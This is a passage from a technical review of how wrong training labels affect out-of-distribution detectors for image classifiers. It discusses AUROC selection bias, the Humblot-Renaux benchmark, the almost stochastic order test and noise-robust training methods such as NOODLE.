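
where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables. It is about 1.5 for 10 settings, 2.4 for 66 and 2.9 for 330. With a true AUROC of 80% and an error of 2 points, the best of 66 equally good settings would appear to reach 84.7%, and the best of 330 would appear to reach 85.8%. Real settings share their test images, and neighbouring layers produce similar scores, so the errors are not independent and the actual excess is smaller.

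By the same formula, this way of reporting favours detectors with many settings. On the ResNet-18, Anthony and colleagues tried 330 combinations of layer and number of neighbours for kNN, and 66 layers for the Mahalanobis detector. MSP had only one setting, so part of kNN's lead over MSP in such a comparison can come from the larger number of attempts.

AUROC is less reliable when it is measured on few images. Anthony and colleagues had 22 photographs with red ink, and in a further test on metal nuts they had eight images for each ink colour. With eight OOD images, a single image can change AUROC by up to 12.5 points. Averaging over 25 training runs reduces the variation between networks but not this error, because every run uses the same eight images.

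The bias matters more for the AUROC values than for the difference between ink colours. On the metal nuts, MSP scored 58.8% for the ink colour closer to that of the nuts and 45.3% for the other. MSP has no setting to select, so selection can't explain this gap, but with eight images per colour the gap could still be due to chance.

Splitting the OOD images into a tuning half and a test half would remove the bias that comes from chance, but not the advantage of knowing the source of the OOD inputs. OpenOOD's protocol leaves the same advantage in place for Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O. Only a tuning set from a different source removes both, as in the experiments of Shafaei and colleagues. If no such set exists, publishing the results for all settings at least lets readers see the median, which is closer than the maximum to what users can expect when they have to pick a layer without knowing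 which works best.

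## Experiments with wrong training labels

Wrong training labels damage the network itself, so even a well-tuned detector receives worse features and logits. Lee and colleagues tested this with three detectors, one type of network and random labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a broader independent test of 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 image classifiers.

### 22 sets of labels

Four of the label sets are clean: those for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 classes, CIFAR-100 with the classes merged into 20 groups, and Clothing1M, a collection of product photographs in 14 classes. Six sets contain real mistakes. Three are the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10, with 9%, 17% and 40% wrong labels. Two are human-labelled versions of CIFAR-100, with 40% wrong labels for the 100 classes and 26% for the 20 groups. The sixth holds the original Clothing1M labels, which come from keywords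 near each picture on shopping websites and are about 38% wrong. Each of these six sets also has a class-dependent and a uniform counterpart, which brings the total to 22.

For each of the 22 sets, the researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network that processes image patches with simple fully connected layers), each with three seeds. They saved each network at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and again at the end of training, which gives 22 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers.

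The clean and noisy versions of a data set differ only in their training labels. The validation and test labels are always clean, so wrong test labels can't explain a drop in accuracy.

The OOD test sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Food-101, satellite photographs, product photographs and six ImageNet classes. Six other ImageNet classes serve as tuning data for the detectors that need it. For each classifier and detector, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report the median AUROC over the seven test sets. The median is insensitive to outliers, so a detector could fail completely on three of the seven sets without lowering its median.

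Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two versions of the Mahalanobis detector. The plain version uses only the last layer's features, while MDSEnsemble adds up the scores from every layer with equal weights. They left out input perturbation to isolate the effect of using several layers. Neither version is the full detector of Lee and colleagues, which perturbs the input and fits the layer weights on OOD examples.

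### Level and loss

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that training with 9% wrong labels in CIFAR-10 lowered the median AUROC over all networks and detectors by more than 5 points. AUROC fell most on the OOD sets that had been easiest to detect with clean labels, so label noise narrows the gap between easy and hard OOD sets.

For individual detectors, they published the AUROC on the best of the 18 classifiers trained on each label set. The table below shows these best cases for CIFAR-10 with human noise. The first four numeric columns give the median AUROC over the seven OOD sets. The last two give each detector's drop in points from clean labels to 40% noise, first using the median and then the mean over those sets.

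| Detector | Clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | Loss, median | Loss, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| ODIN | 91.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| ReAct | 90.9 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| ASH-S | 88.3 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| kNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
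| Mahalanobis, last layer | 96.1 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 86.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| MDSEnsemble | 92.6 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 5.9 | 10.9 |

GRAM computes correlations between features at every layer and checks whether they fall within the range seen for the predicted class.

The Mahalanobis detector has a higher AUROC than MSP at every noise rate, but label noise lowers both AUROCs by about the same amount. The Mahalanobis detector's lead is 4.7 points with clean labels and 4.3 points at 40% noise. The share of ID–OOD pairs it ranks wrongly more than triples, from 3.9% to 13.3%, while MSP's share doubles from 8.7% to 17.5%. The Mahalanobis detector is thus the better of the two under this noise, but it isn't robust in the strict sense.

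By contrast, RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the activations before computing the energy score, had a best-case AUROC of 81.8% with clean labels and 82.6% with 40% human label noise. But it was the weakest of the 20 detectors on clean labels and only matched MSP with noise, so its robustness to wrong labels is of little use to someone who needs good detection.

### The best of 18 networks

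Best-case results are an unreliable basis for comparing losses. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's median AUROC over the OOD sets is 87.9% at 9% human label noise and 92.4% at 17%, although there is no good reason why more wrong labels should help. The corresponding means are 88.7% and 89.1%, so most of the anomaly comes from using the median.

The rest may come from selecting the best network, which has the same effect as selecting the best setting on the test data. If the AUROC values of the 18 classifiers were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be about 9 points above the average. The best cases of two equally harmful label sets would then differ by about 3 points on average, by chance. The actual classifiers are not fully independent, since they include pairs of checkpoints from the same training run.

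A single network that does well by chance can also raise the best-case results of several detectors at once. Eight of the 20 detectors have a higher best case at 17% human label noise than at 9%, and most of these compute their score from the logits. If the same network was the best for all of them, the errors in their best-case results would go in the same direction.

Selecting the best network favours detectors whose performance varies most between networks, because their best result is furthest above their average. It also leaves unclear which network produced each result. The clean and noisy values in one row of the table may come from different architectures, so the difference between them could reflect the change of network as well as the labels. A user would have to pick the network without seeing its AUROC on the OOD test images. The average loss of AUROC for each architecture, with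 the spread over seeds, would measure robustness more directly.

The ranking of the detectors by how much they lose also depends on whether the median or the mean is used. ASH-S loses the least by the median, but about as much as MSP by the mean. GRAM has the second-smallest loss in the table by the median and the second-largest by the mean, because it fails on some OOD sets, which affects the mean but not the median. By either measure, every detector in the table does worse with 40% noise than with clean labels.

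### Misclassified images and OOD images

The AUROC identity implies that part of the drop in AUROC comes from lower classification accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured both AUROCs in the identity, one for correctly classified ID images and one for misclassified ID images, on all 396 classifiers.

For MSP, the median AUROC between misclassified ID images and OOD images was about 50%, which is chance, and it hardly depended on the classifier's accuracy. Only GRAM, ViM and the two Mahalanobis versions had medians of at least 60%. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. None of the other 16 detectors had a median above 55%. Most of these 16 work well on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier largely because it makes few mistakes, so this weakness has little effect on their overall AUROC.

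This explains why MSP's overall AUROC correlated more strongly with classifier accuracy than any other detector's did. The correlation was generally weaker for detectors that use earlier parts of the network. Label noise made OOD performance harder to predict from accuracy for all detectors except kNN and a variant of the Mahalanobis detector.

In the supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested how well each score separates correct from incorrect predictions on ID images. Sixteen of the 20 detectors, including MSP, ODIN and kNN, were better at this than at separating ID from OOD images. GRAM and the two Mahalanobis versions were better at OOD detection, and ViM showed no clear difference. For most detectors, the gap appeared with clean labels and grew with noisy ones.

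Whether this is a defect depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If a person reviews them, rejecting a photograph of a cat that the classifier would have labelled a dog is useful, although it counts as an error under the usual AUROC because the photograph is in-distribution. But if the detector is meant to signal that a new kind of object has appeared, rejecting a misclassified cat is a false alarm, and label noise makes such false alarms more common.

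### The almost stochastic order test

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the almost stochastic order test to compare two methods over many networks. The test checks whether one method's results are higher than the other's across the whole distribution, not just on average. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) describe the test in *deep-significance* and provide the software that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used.

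Let $q_A(t)$ be the AUROC below which a share $t$ of method A's results lie, and $q_B(t)$ the same for method B. If $q_A(t)$ is at least as high as $q_B(t)$ for every $t$, A is better in the strict sense of stochastic order. Real results rarely meet this condition, so the test measures how badly they violate it:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_{V}\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2dt}{\int_0^1\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2dt},\qquad V=\{t: q_A(t)<q_B(t)\}$$

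Suppose method A has AUROC values of 80, 86 and 90 on three networks, and B has 82, 84 and 85. After sorting, the differences (A minus B) are −2, 2 and 5, with squares of 4, 4 and 25. Only the first difference favours B, so $\varepsilon$ is its square divided by the sum of all three, 4/33, or 0.12. A value of 0 means that A is ahead in every sorted pair, and 1 means that B is.

Three networks are too few to know the true distributions. The test therefore resamples the results many times to estimate the uncertainty of $\varepsilon$, and adds a margin to obtain an upper bound, $\varepsilon_{\min}$:

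$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\varepsilon+1.64\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}\;\hat\sigma$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of results for the two methods, $\hat\sigma$ comes from the resampling, and 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call A better than B if $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is below 0.5.

The 0.5 threshold is lenient. Ulmer and colleagues simulated pairs of methods, drawing five results for each from the same normal distribution. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly declared the first method better in 21.6% of cases, compared with 6% for a threshold of 0.2. With 20 results per method, the rates were 17% and 2.8%. They recommend 0.2, which roughly matches the usual significance level of 5%. However, in one simulation with five results per method and means a third of a standard deviation apart, the 0.2 threshold missed 87% of the real differences.

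The test also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If the differences in the example were −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 points, $\varepsilon$ would still be 0.12, so a tiny but consistent gain can produce a value near zero.

### Which images carry the wrong labels

At the same noise rate, the test found no difference in classification accuracy between human, class-dependent and uniform noise. OOD detection did differ. Over all networks, most detectors coped best with human noise and worst with uniform noise. The best cases at about 40% noise show the pattern on CIFAR-100, but not on Clothing1M. The values are AUROC in percent, with the median over the OOD sets:

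| Detector | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: human | CIFAR-100: class-dependent | CIFAR-100: uniform | Clothing1M: clean | Clothing1M: web labels | Clothing1M: class-dependent | Clothing1M: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| Energy | 81.4 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 85.2 | 76.3 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| kNN | 83.3 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
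| Mahalanobis, last layer | 80.1 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 92.4 |
| GRAM | 82.9 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 95.4 |

On CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, uniform noise gave a lower best case than human noise for 18 of the 20 detectors. The exceptions were GRAM and MDSEnsemble, the two that use every layer. On Clothing1M, the real mistakes gave a lower best case than uniform noise for 15 of the 20 detectors, but for only 9 when results are averaged over the OOD sets, so the best cases on Clothing1M don't show which noise is worse. The claim that uniform noise does the most harm is based on the distributions over all networks, which are better evidence.

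In contrast to these results, the calculation for an ideal classifier implied that uniform noise would leave the order of ID images intact and class-dependent noise would not. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest an explanation for the results in trained networks. When mistakes are spread at random, a network can't learn which images or classes to be unsure about, so its confidence falls on all ID images. When mistakes are concentrated in certain classes or on ambiguous images, it can remain confident about the rest.

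The explanation may be incomplete because the calculation leaves out OOD images. If uniform noise lowers an ID image's confidence from 0.70 to 0.43, an OOD image with a confidence of 0.50 now scores higher than the ID image, unless its confidence also drops. Human noise mostly lowers the confidence of blurred or ambiguous images, many of which already had low scores.

Uniform label noise needs no annotators, so anyone can add it to a clean data set to test a detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend it as a worst case, but the results for Clothing1M suggest that a detector that passes such a test might still do worse with labels taken from the web.

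### Early stopping, temperature and perturbation

Stopping training early, before a network memorises its wrong labels, usually improves accuracy. It also improved OOD detection for almost all of the 20 detectors. However, it tended not to make detection less sensitive to label noise, and AUROC could fall faster for each point of accuracy lost to noise in the early-stopped networks than in the fully trained ones.

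The stopping point came from clean validation labels, which someone with noisy training data may not have. With uniform noise, noisy validation labels should do nearly as well. A network with true accuracy $a$ agrees on average with the following share of such labels:

$$(1-\eta)\,a+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\,(1-a)=\frac{\eta}{K-1}+r\,a$$

The share of noisy validation labels that a network matches rises with its true accuracy $a$, so the best epoch still scores highest on average. But with ten classes and 40% noise, accuracies of 90% and 88% are measured as 54.4% and 53.3%, and the smaller gap takes more validation images to detect. Human noise is a bigger problem, because a network that has learned the annotators' typical mistakes scores higher when it repeats them.

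Changing the temperature helped or hurt depending on how Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose it. The standard method picks the temperature that makes the correct labels of ID validation images most likely. In networks trained on noisy labels, plain MSP did better than MSP with this temperature ($\varepsilon_{\min}=0.15$). MSP with a temperature chosen by detection performance on the OOD tuning images did better than plain MSP ($\varepsilon_{\min}=0.05$), but the gain was too small to matter in practice.

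The confidence ceiling may explain the harm. Suppose a network trained with 40% uniform noise gives its predicted class a probability of 0.6 and each of the nine others 0.044. If 90% of its predictions are correct, maximising the likelihood of the clean validation labels gives a temperature of about 0.59, which raises 0.6 to 0.9. The probabilities are now accurate, but a temperature below 1 makes the score depend more on the runner-up class alone, while Liang and colleagues mostly found high temperatures better for OOD detection. This would fit the method's particularly poor results with synthetic noise and after early stopping, since networks stopped early have had less time to memorise their labels and exceed the ceiling.

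ODIN's input perturbation did not help. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tuned its size with the temperature fixed at 1, the selected size was zero more often as the noise rate rose. Training on wrong labels may weaken or remove the steeper gradients of ID images that the perturbation relies on. Reusing a perturbation size from a cleanly trained network on one trained with wrong labels could therefore make detection worse.

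### Many noisy labels or few clean ones

Some detectors need class labels in their fitting set. A user with noisy training labels and a small clean validation set can fit such a detector on either set. In the CIFAR experiments, the training set had 50,000 images, up to 40% of them mislabelled, and the clean validation set had 1,000. For Clothing1M, the training set had 24,637 images and the clean validation set had 7,465.

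Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared using the noisy training set with using the clean set for detectors that rely on class labels. The plain Mahalanobis detector did better with the noisy set ($\varepsilon_{\min}=0.19$). The relative Mahalanobis detector, which subtracts a distance that ignores class, and OpenMax, which uses distances from each class's mean logits, also did better with the noisy set (both $\varepsilon_{\min}=0$). SHE, which compares an input's features with the mean features of its predicted class, showed no significant difference. GRAM did slightly better with the clean set, but its $\varepsilon_{\min}$ of 0.23 is too high to meet the stricter threshold of 0.2.

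The number of images probably explains much of the Mahalanobis result. The MLP-Mixer for CIFAR has 512 features, and 1,000 examples are barely enough to estimate their covariance. On CIFAR-100, each class mean would also be estimated from only about ten clean images. A larger clean set might well have done better, so the result does not show that noisy labels are harmless.

Uniform label noise would pull the class means together if the features stayed fixed, but memorisation may also limit this effect. A network that has memorised a cat image as a dog may place the image's features among those of dog images, where they match the wrong label. The class means computed from the noisy labels would then stay farther apart than the calculation predicts.

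It makes sense that GRAM works better with clean data, because it relies on ranges. A single image in the wrong class can widen a range and make unusual inputs look normal, whereas a few such images hardly change a mean over thousands.

The two fitting sets differ in the quality and number of their labels, and the network has trained on only one of them. Features of training images tend to be more typical of their class than features of new images. Fitting on random subsets of 1,000 training images, once with noisy and once with clean labels, would separate these effects.

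### Detectors that use several layers

GRAM and MDSEnsemble lost the least AUROC for each point of accuracy lost. Both use several layers, which may make a detector more robust to wrong labels. A possible reason is that early layers respond to edges and textures, which depend less on the class labels. Greater robustness from using several layers would also fit Lee and colleagues' claim that their multi-layer detector withstands random labels.

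This advantage depends on the architecture. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got the best results for both detectors on the ResNet-18. On the MLP-Mixer and the transformer, AUROC was often below 50%, which means the detectors tended to rank OOD images as more normal than ID images. These failures are unlikely to appear in the best-case tables, which report only the best of 18 classifiers. Scores based on logits or softmax probabilities did not visibly depend on the architecture.

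A score with an AUROC below 50% is still informative, because reversing it would bring the AUROC above 50%. Lee and colleagues' regression could reverse or ignore the scores from individual layers, whereas MDSEnsemble gives every layer the same weight. The failures therefore don't refute Lee and colleagues' claim about the full detector, but they show that its robustness can't come from adding up layers alone and may depend on OOD tuning data or the type of network.

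MDSEnsemble also works mainly on far OOD sets. On CIFAR-10 with 40% human noise, its best-case AUROC had a median of 83.0% across OOD sets but a mean of only 77.2%. Among single-layer detectors, those that measure distances in feature space did best overall under noise. SHE was an exception, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute partly to the fact that it summarizes each class by a single mean, computed only from correctly classified images.

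### Birds and aircraft

All of these networks were trained from scratch, and most of the OOD images looked very different from the training data. In practice, people often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the unknown classes may closely resemble the known ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some pretrained networks on half of the classes in a dataset of bird species, and others on half of the classes in a dataset of aircraft models. The remaining classes served as OOD data, in three groups of increasing difficulty.

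These collections do not come in both clean and human-labelled versions, so the experiments used uniform noise in the training labels. More noise lowered AUROC, as did OOD classes that were more similar to the ID classes. Noise also pushed the AUROC between misclassified ID images and OOD images towards 50%. All 20 detectors separated these two groups poorly.

So pretraining does not remove the problem, but the experiment can't show whether it reduces it, because it included no networks trained from scratch on the same birds and aircraft. The experiment also doesn't test the kind of labelling errors one would expect people to make here. An amateur who mislabels a gull will usually choose another kind of gull, whereas uniform noise is just as likely to label it a hummingbird.

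### Independent evidence and other kinds of data

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by Pan and colleagues (2022), which found that uniform label noise harms OOD detection with deep ensembles and MC dropout. Both methods estimate uncertainty from several predictions for the same input. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) proposes a training method intended to make detection robust to such noise.

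*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) comes closest to testing the split between correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. It applied the energy score to networks trained with methods designed for noisy labels. For one of these methods, the AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 71% with clean labels and about 50% with noisy ones.

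This agrees with the earlier result that a noisy classifier's mistakes are hard to tell from OOD images, but it differs on the cause. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that MSP has this weakness regardless of the classifier's accuracy, so label noise does harm mainly by causing more mistakes. In the newer comparison, the network trained on noisy labels made fewer mistakes than the one trained on clean labels, but its mistakes were harder to tell from OOD images. A network would not usually make fewer mistakes after training on worse labels, so the two networks may have differed in more than their labels. Most of the preprint's benchmark results also come from single training runs.

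Mao and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to low-confidence mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, AUROC against far OOD images was about 0.5 for these mistakes and 0.9 for confident ones. Part of this difference is expected, because they sorted the images by MSP and then measured the energy score, which is computed from the same logits. Their feature measurements are more independent evidence. In a CIFAR-100 setting with 50% noise, the features of misclassified images had an estimated dimension of 8.8, closer to the 10.8 of OOD images than to the 12.6 of correctly classified ones.

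None of these experiments shows how post-hoc detectors respond to training images that belong to no known class. *A noisy elephant in the room* covers only wrong labels within the known classes, a limit that *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) also points out. Image sets collected from the web often include images from outside the known classes. A network trained to label some of these as "shirt" may classify similar images as belonging to a known class, and changing the detector's threshold would not fix this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list detectors that require special training, other training objectives and the removal of noisy labels as open questions.

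Outside images, research on label noise has mostly measured the quality of models' predictions rather than OOD detection. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, studied text classification with BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that methods for handling noisy labels did not always improve its performance and sometimes worsened it. They did not test OOD detection. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites work on noisy labels in drug discovery and machine fault diagnosis, but this work concerns how accurate a model's predictions remain on data from a new source, not whether a detector recognises such data. There seems to be no comparable test of post-hoc detectors on text, sound or sensor data.

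## Tests of training methods meant to withstand wrong labels

Researchers have developed many training methods that change how a network learns from wrong labels, for use when the labels cannot be corrected. They judge these methods mainly by accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Higher accuracy should also raise a detector's AUROC if nothing else changes. Two groups have tested whether better accuracy brings better detection.

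### What the methods optimise

*Addressing Out of Distribution Label Noise in Webly Labelled Data* (Albert, 2022) divides training methods meant to withstand wrong labels into those that guess the true labels and those that limit the influence of doubtful labels.

Loss correction with a transition matrix belongs to the first group. The entry $T_{jk}$ of the matrix is the probability that an image of class $j$ carries the label $k$. The network outputs probabilities $p_j(x)$ for the true classes, and the matrix turns them into probabilities for the noisy label $\tilde y$ before training computes the loss:

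$$\mathcal L=-\log\sum_j p_j(x)\,T_{j\tilde y}$$

With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the network can give an image's class a probability of 1, which the matrix converts to 0.6 for the matching label. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the user discards the matrix after training because the aim is to predict the clean label.

The matrix is usually unknown, so the network has to learn it too. The noisy labels alone do not determine it, because a matrix that changes nothing, combined with a network that has learned the noisy probabilities, fits them equally well. One method, VolMinNet, therefore adds a penalty that favours matrices with a small determinant.

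Uniform noise does not change how an ideal classifier ranks ID images, so any benefit of the correction for OOD detection must come from what a real network learns. With class-dependent noise, the correction can also fix the order of the scores.

Robust loss functions limit the influence of doubtful labels. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) replaces the usual loss $-\log p$ with $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the given label. This multiplies the label's usual influence on the network by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, a label with a probability of 1% has 4% of its usual influence. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) keeps the usual loss and adds a term that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

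Sample selection relies on networks' tendency to learn correct labels first, which leaves wrongly labelled images with a high loss early in training. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the images with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. DivideMix adds semi-supervised relabelling by splitting the training images into low-loss and high-loss groups and replacing the labels of the high-loss group with the networks' own predictions.

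### Low-rank features

Al Azad and Ibrahim, whose work appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on unreliable data, point out that loss correction acts on the class probabilities, whereas distance-based detectors use the features. Their method, NOODLE, therefore adds a penalty on the features:

1. Pass a batch of training images through the network and rescale each feature vector to length one.
2. Find the $K$ directions that capture most of these vectors, where $K$ is normally the number of classes, and collect them in a matrix $Q$.
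3. Split each vector $h(x_n)$ into its projection onto these directions, $QQ^\top h(x_n)$, and a residual.
4. Add the lengths of the residuals to a noise-robust loss, such as the one with a transition matrix, and update the network:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}+\lambda\sum_n\lVert h(x_n)-QQ^\top h(x_n)\rVert$$

5. After training, store the rescaled projections of the training images and score new inputs by a kNN or Mahalanobis distance.

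The reasoning is that a network trained on clean labels places the images of each class close together, so a few directions describe nearly all its features. Wrong labels make these groups less distinct. The penalty pushes the features back towards a few directions without using any labels.

The detector does not project a new input onto the $K$ directions, so any part of the input outside them adds to its distance from the stored vectors. If that part has length 0.6 after rescaling, the input is at least 0.63 away from every stored vector.

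The number of directions, $K$, has to be smaller than the batch size. Batches for the ten-class data sets contain 64 images, so their features span at most 64 directions, and a $K$ of 100 would leave no residual to penalise. For data sets with many classes, Al Azad and Ibrahim suggest setting $K$ to the number of broader groups of classes.

### Better accuracy with worse detection

Al Azad and Ibrahim trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 30% and 50% uniform label noise, on the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on Animal-10N, a set of images of easily confused animals with real labelling mistakes. The OOD sets were SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, Textures and three collections of scenes, all far from the training data.

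The table shows FPR95 averaged over the six sets, with classification accuracy for the two noisiest human label sets. All values are in percent. Every row uses the kNN score except NOODLE's, which shows its best variant and so may use the Mahalanobis distance. "CM" is loss correction with a learned transition matrix and no penalty on it.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: uniform 10% | CIFAR-10: uniform 50% | CIFAR-10: human 40% | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: human 40% | Accuracy |
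|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.1 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 32.5 | 80.8 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| SCE | 19.7 | 20.7 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 83.5 | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| GCE | 18.6 | 20.2 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 58.2 |
| Co-teaching | 81.9 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 46.2 |
| DivideMix | 40.8 | 56.2 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 80.2 | 56.3 | 33.3 |
| CM | 18.3 | 18.5 | 31.4 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 49.5 | 59.1 |
| VolMinNet | 15.0 | 16.6 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
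| NOODLE | 14.4 | 13.3 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 83.5 | 36.5 | 60.9 |

The CIFAR-100 results show most clearly that a method can restore accuracy without restoring OOD detection. SCE, GCE, CM and VolMinNet all raise accuracy by 6 to 8 points over ordinary training, but they also raise the share of OOD images accepted by 3 to 25 points.

The same four methods work well under uniform noise, cutting FPR95 by more than 13 points when 10% of labels are wrong. Al Azad and Ibrahim's description of noise-robust methods as "largely ineffective" for OOD detection is too strong for these cases. The four methods also help with the less noisy human labels. Averaged over the three CIFAR-10 label sets with about 17% wrong labels, FPR95 falls from 31.6% with ordinary training to between 20.7% and 24.0%.

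A transition matrix can describe class-dependent noise but not human mistakes that depend on the individual image. This may be why CM and VolMinNet do worse than ordinary training at 40% human noise. But SCE and GCE, which don't use one, also do slightly worse there.

The results for Co-teaching and DivideMix are less informative. At 40% human noise on CIFAR-10, Co-teaching has the highest accuracy and the worst detection, but its FPR95 is equally bad with clean labels, so the noise can't be the cause of the poor detection. DivideMix reaches only 81.2% accuracy with clean labels, 12 points less than ordinary training, which suggests that it did not train properly in this set-up.

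### How large NOODLE's advantage is

NOODLE has the lowest average FPR95 in all 11 settings of the main comparison. Al Azad and Ibrahim report its gains as relative reductions. On CIFAR-10 with 40% human noise, for instance, their 9.5% reduction means that NOODLE's FPR95 is 2.9 percentage points lower than the 30.9% of the best competitor, a variant of the kNN detector. On CIFAR-100, it is 6.6 points lower than the best competitor's.

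They do not report how many times they trained each network. The three label sets with about 17% noise give a rough idea of the variation, since they contain the same images and almost the same share of mistakes. With ordinary training, FPR95 on these sets was 35.5%, 32.0% and 27.3%, so a lead of 3 points on a single label set could be due to chance. NOODLE beat the best competitor on each of the three sets, by 2.6 to 5.3 points, which is stronger evidence.

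Results also differ widely between OOD collections, which an average does not show. On CIFAR-100, NOODLE lowers FPR95 for LSUN from 28.1% with ordinary training to 1.8%, but raises it for SVHN from 11.1% to 44.7%. Ordinary training would therefore work better for a user whose OOD inputs resemble the house numbers in SVHN.

For SCE at 40% human noise on CIFAR-10, the main table gives an average FPR95 of 34.5%, but the supplement gives 25.6%, which would beat NOODLE. The supplement's iSUN entry nearly repeats its LSUN entry. If the iSUN entry were 65.7%, close to SCE's 61.7% at 30% uniform noise, the average would match the main table. The 34.5% average is therefore probably correct, and NOODLE probably keeps its lead.

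### Uncertainty collapse

Mao and colleagues use "uncertainty collapse" to describe when a fixed post-hoc score can no longer separate low-confidence misclassified ID images from OOD images. They measure it by the AUROC between the two groups but set no threshold for calling a network collapsed.

They compared seven training methods that mostly build on sample selection, relabelling or contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Their CIFAR tests covered uniform noise from 20% to 90%, class-dependent noise of 40% and human labels. They also tested on Animal-10N and Food-101N, a collection of food photographs from the web. The main score was the energy score. Each CIFAR collection served as the near OOD set for the other, and the far sets were SVHN, LSUN, Places, Textures and MNIST.

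These are the results with 50% uniform noise, with accuracy and AUROC in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 95.1 | 80.2 | 67.6 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| L2B | 88.4 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 60.3 |
| PSSCL | 95.6 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
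| UNICON | 93.7 | 81.6 | 92.9 | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| RRL | 93.9 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |
| ProMix | 97.3 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |

On CIFAR-100, six of the methods have accuracies within 5 points of one another. On near OOD images, five of them have AUROCs between 75.7% and 77.4%, while RRL has an AUROC of 47.8%. The same five differ much more on far OOD images, where their AUROCs range from 60.4% to 76.1%.

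Accuracy is still a useful guide to detection across the whole benchmark, where Mao and colleagues found that it had a correlation of about 0.71 with AUROC. Results on real labelling mistakes are mixed. On Food-101N, RRL has both the best accuracy and the best detection. On human-labelled CIFAR-100, L2B is 15 points less accurate than PSSCL but has a slightly higher AUROC (79.2% against 78.0%).

The benchmark can show that equally accurate networks differ in how well they detect OOD inputs. But it includes no OOD results for ordinary training on noisy labels, so it can't show whether any of the seven methods recovers detection performance that ordinary training would lose.

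### Whether misclassified images explain the failures

The AUROC identity limits how much of the failure can come from low-confidence mistakes, which Mao and colleagues consider the main cause. With 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix has an accuracy of 96.1% and an AUROC of 69.7% on far OOD images. It misclassifies only 3.9% of the ID images, so these can lower AUROC by at most 3.9 points. Even if they all ranked below every OOD image, AUROC for the correctly classified images would be only 69.7 / 0.961, or 72.5%. Most of the failure must therefore come from images it classifies correctly.

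For RRL with 50% noise, the same calculation gives an AUROC between 48% and 54% for correctly classified images, which is close to chance. The overlap between mistakes and OOD images may be real, but it explains only a small part of these failures.

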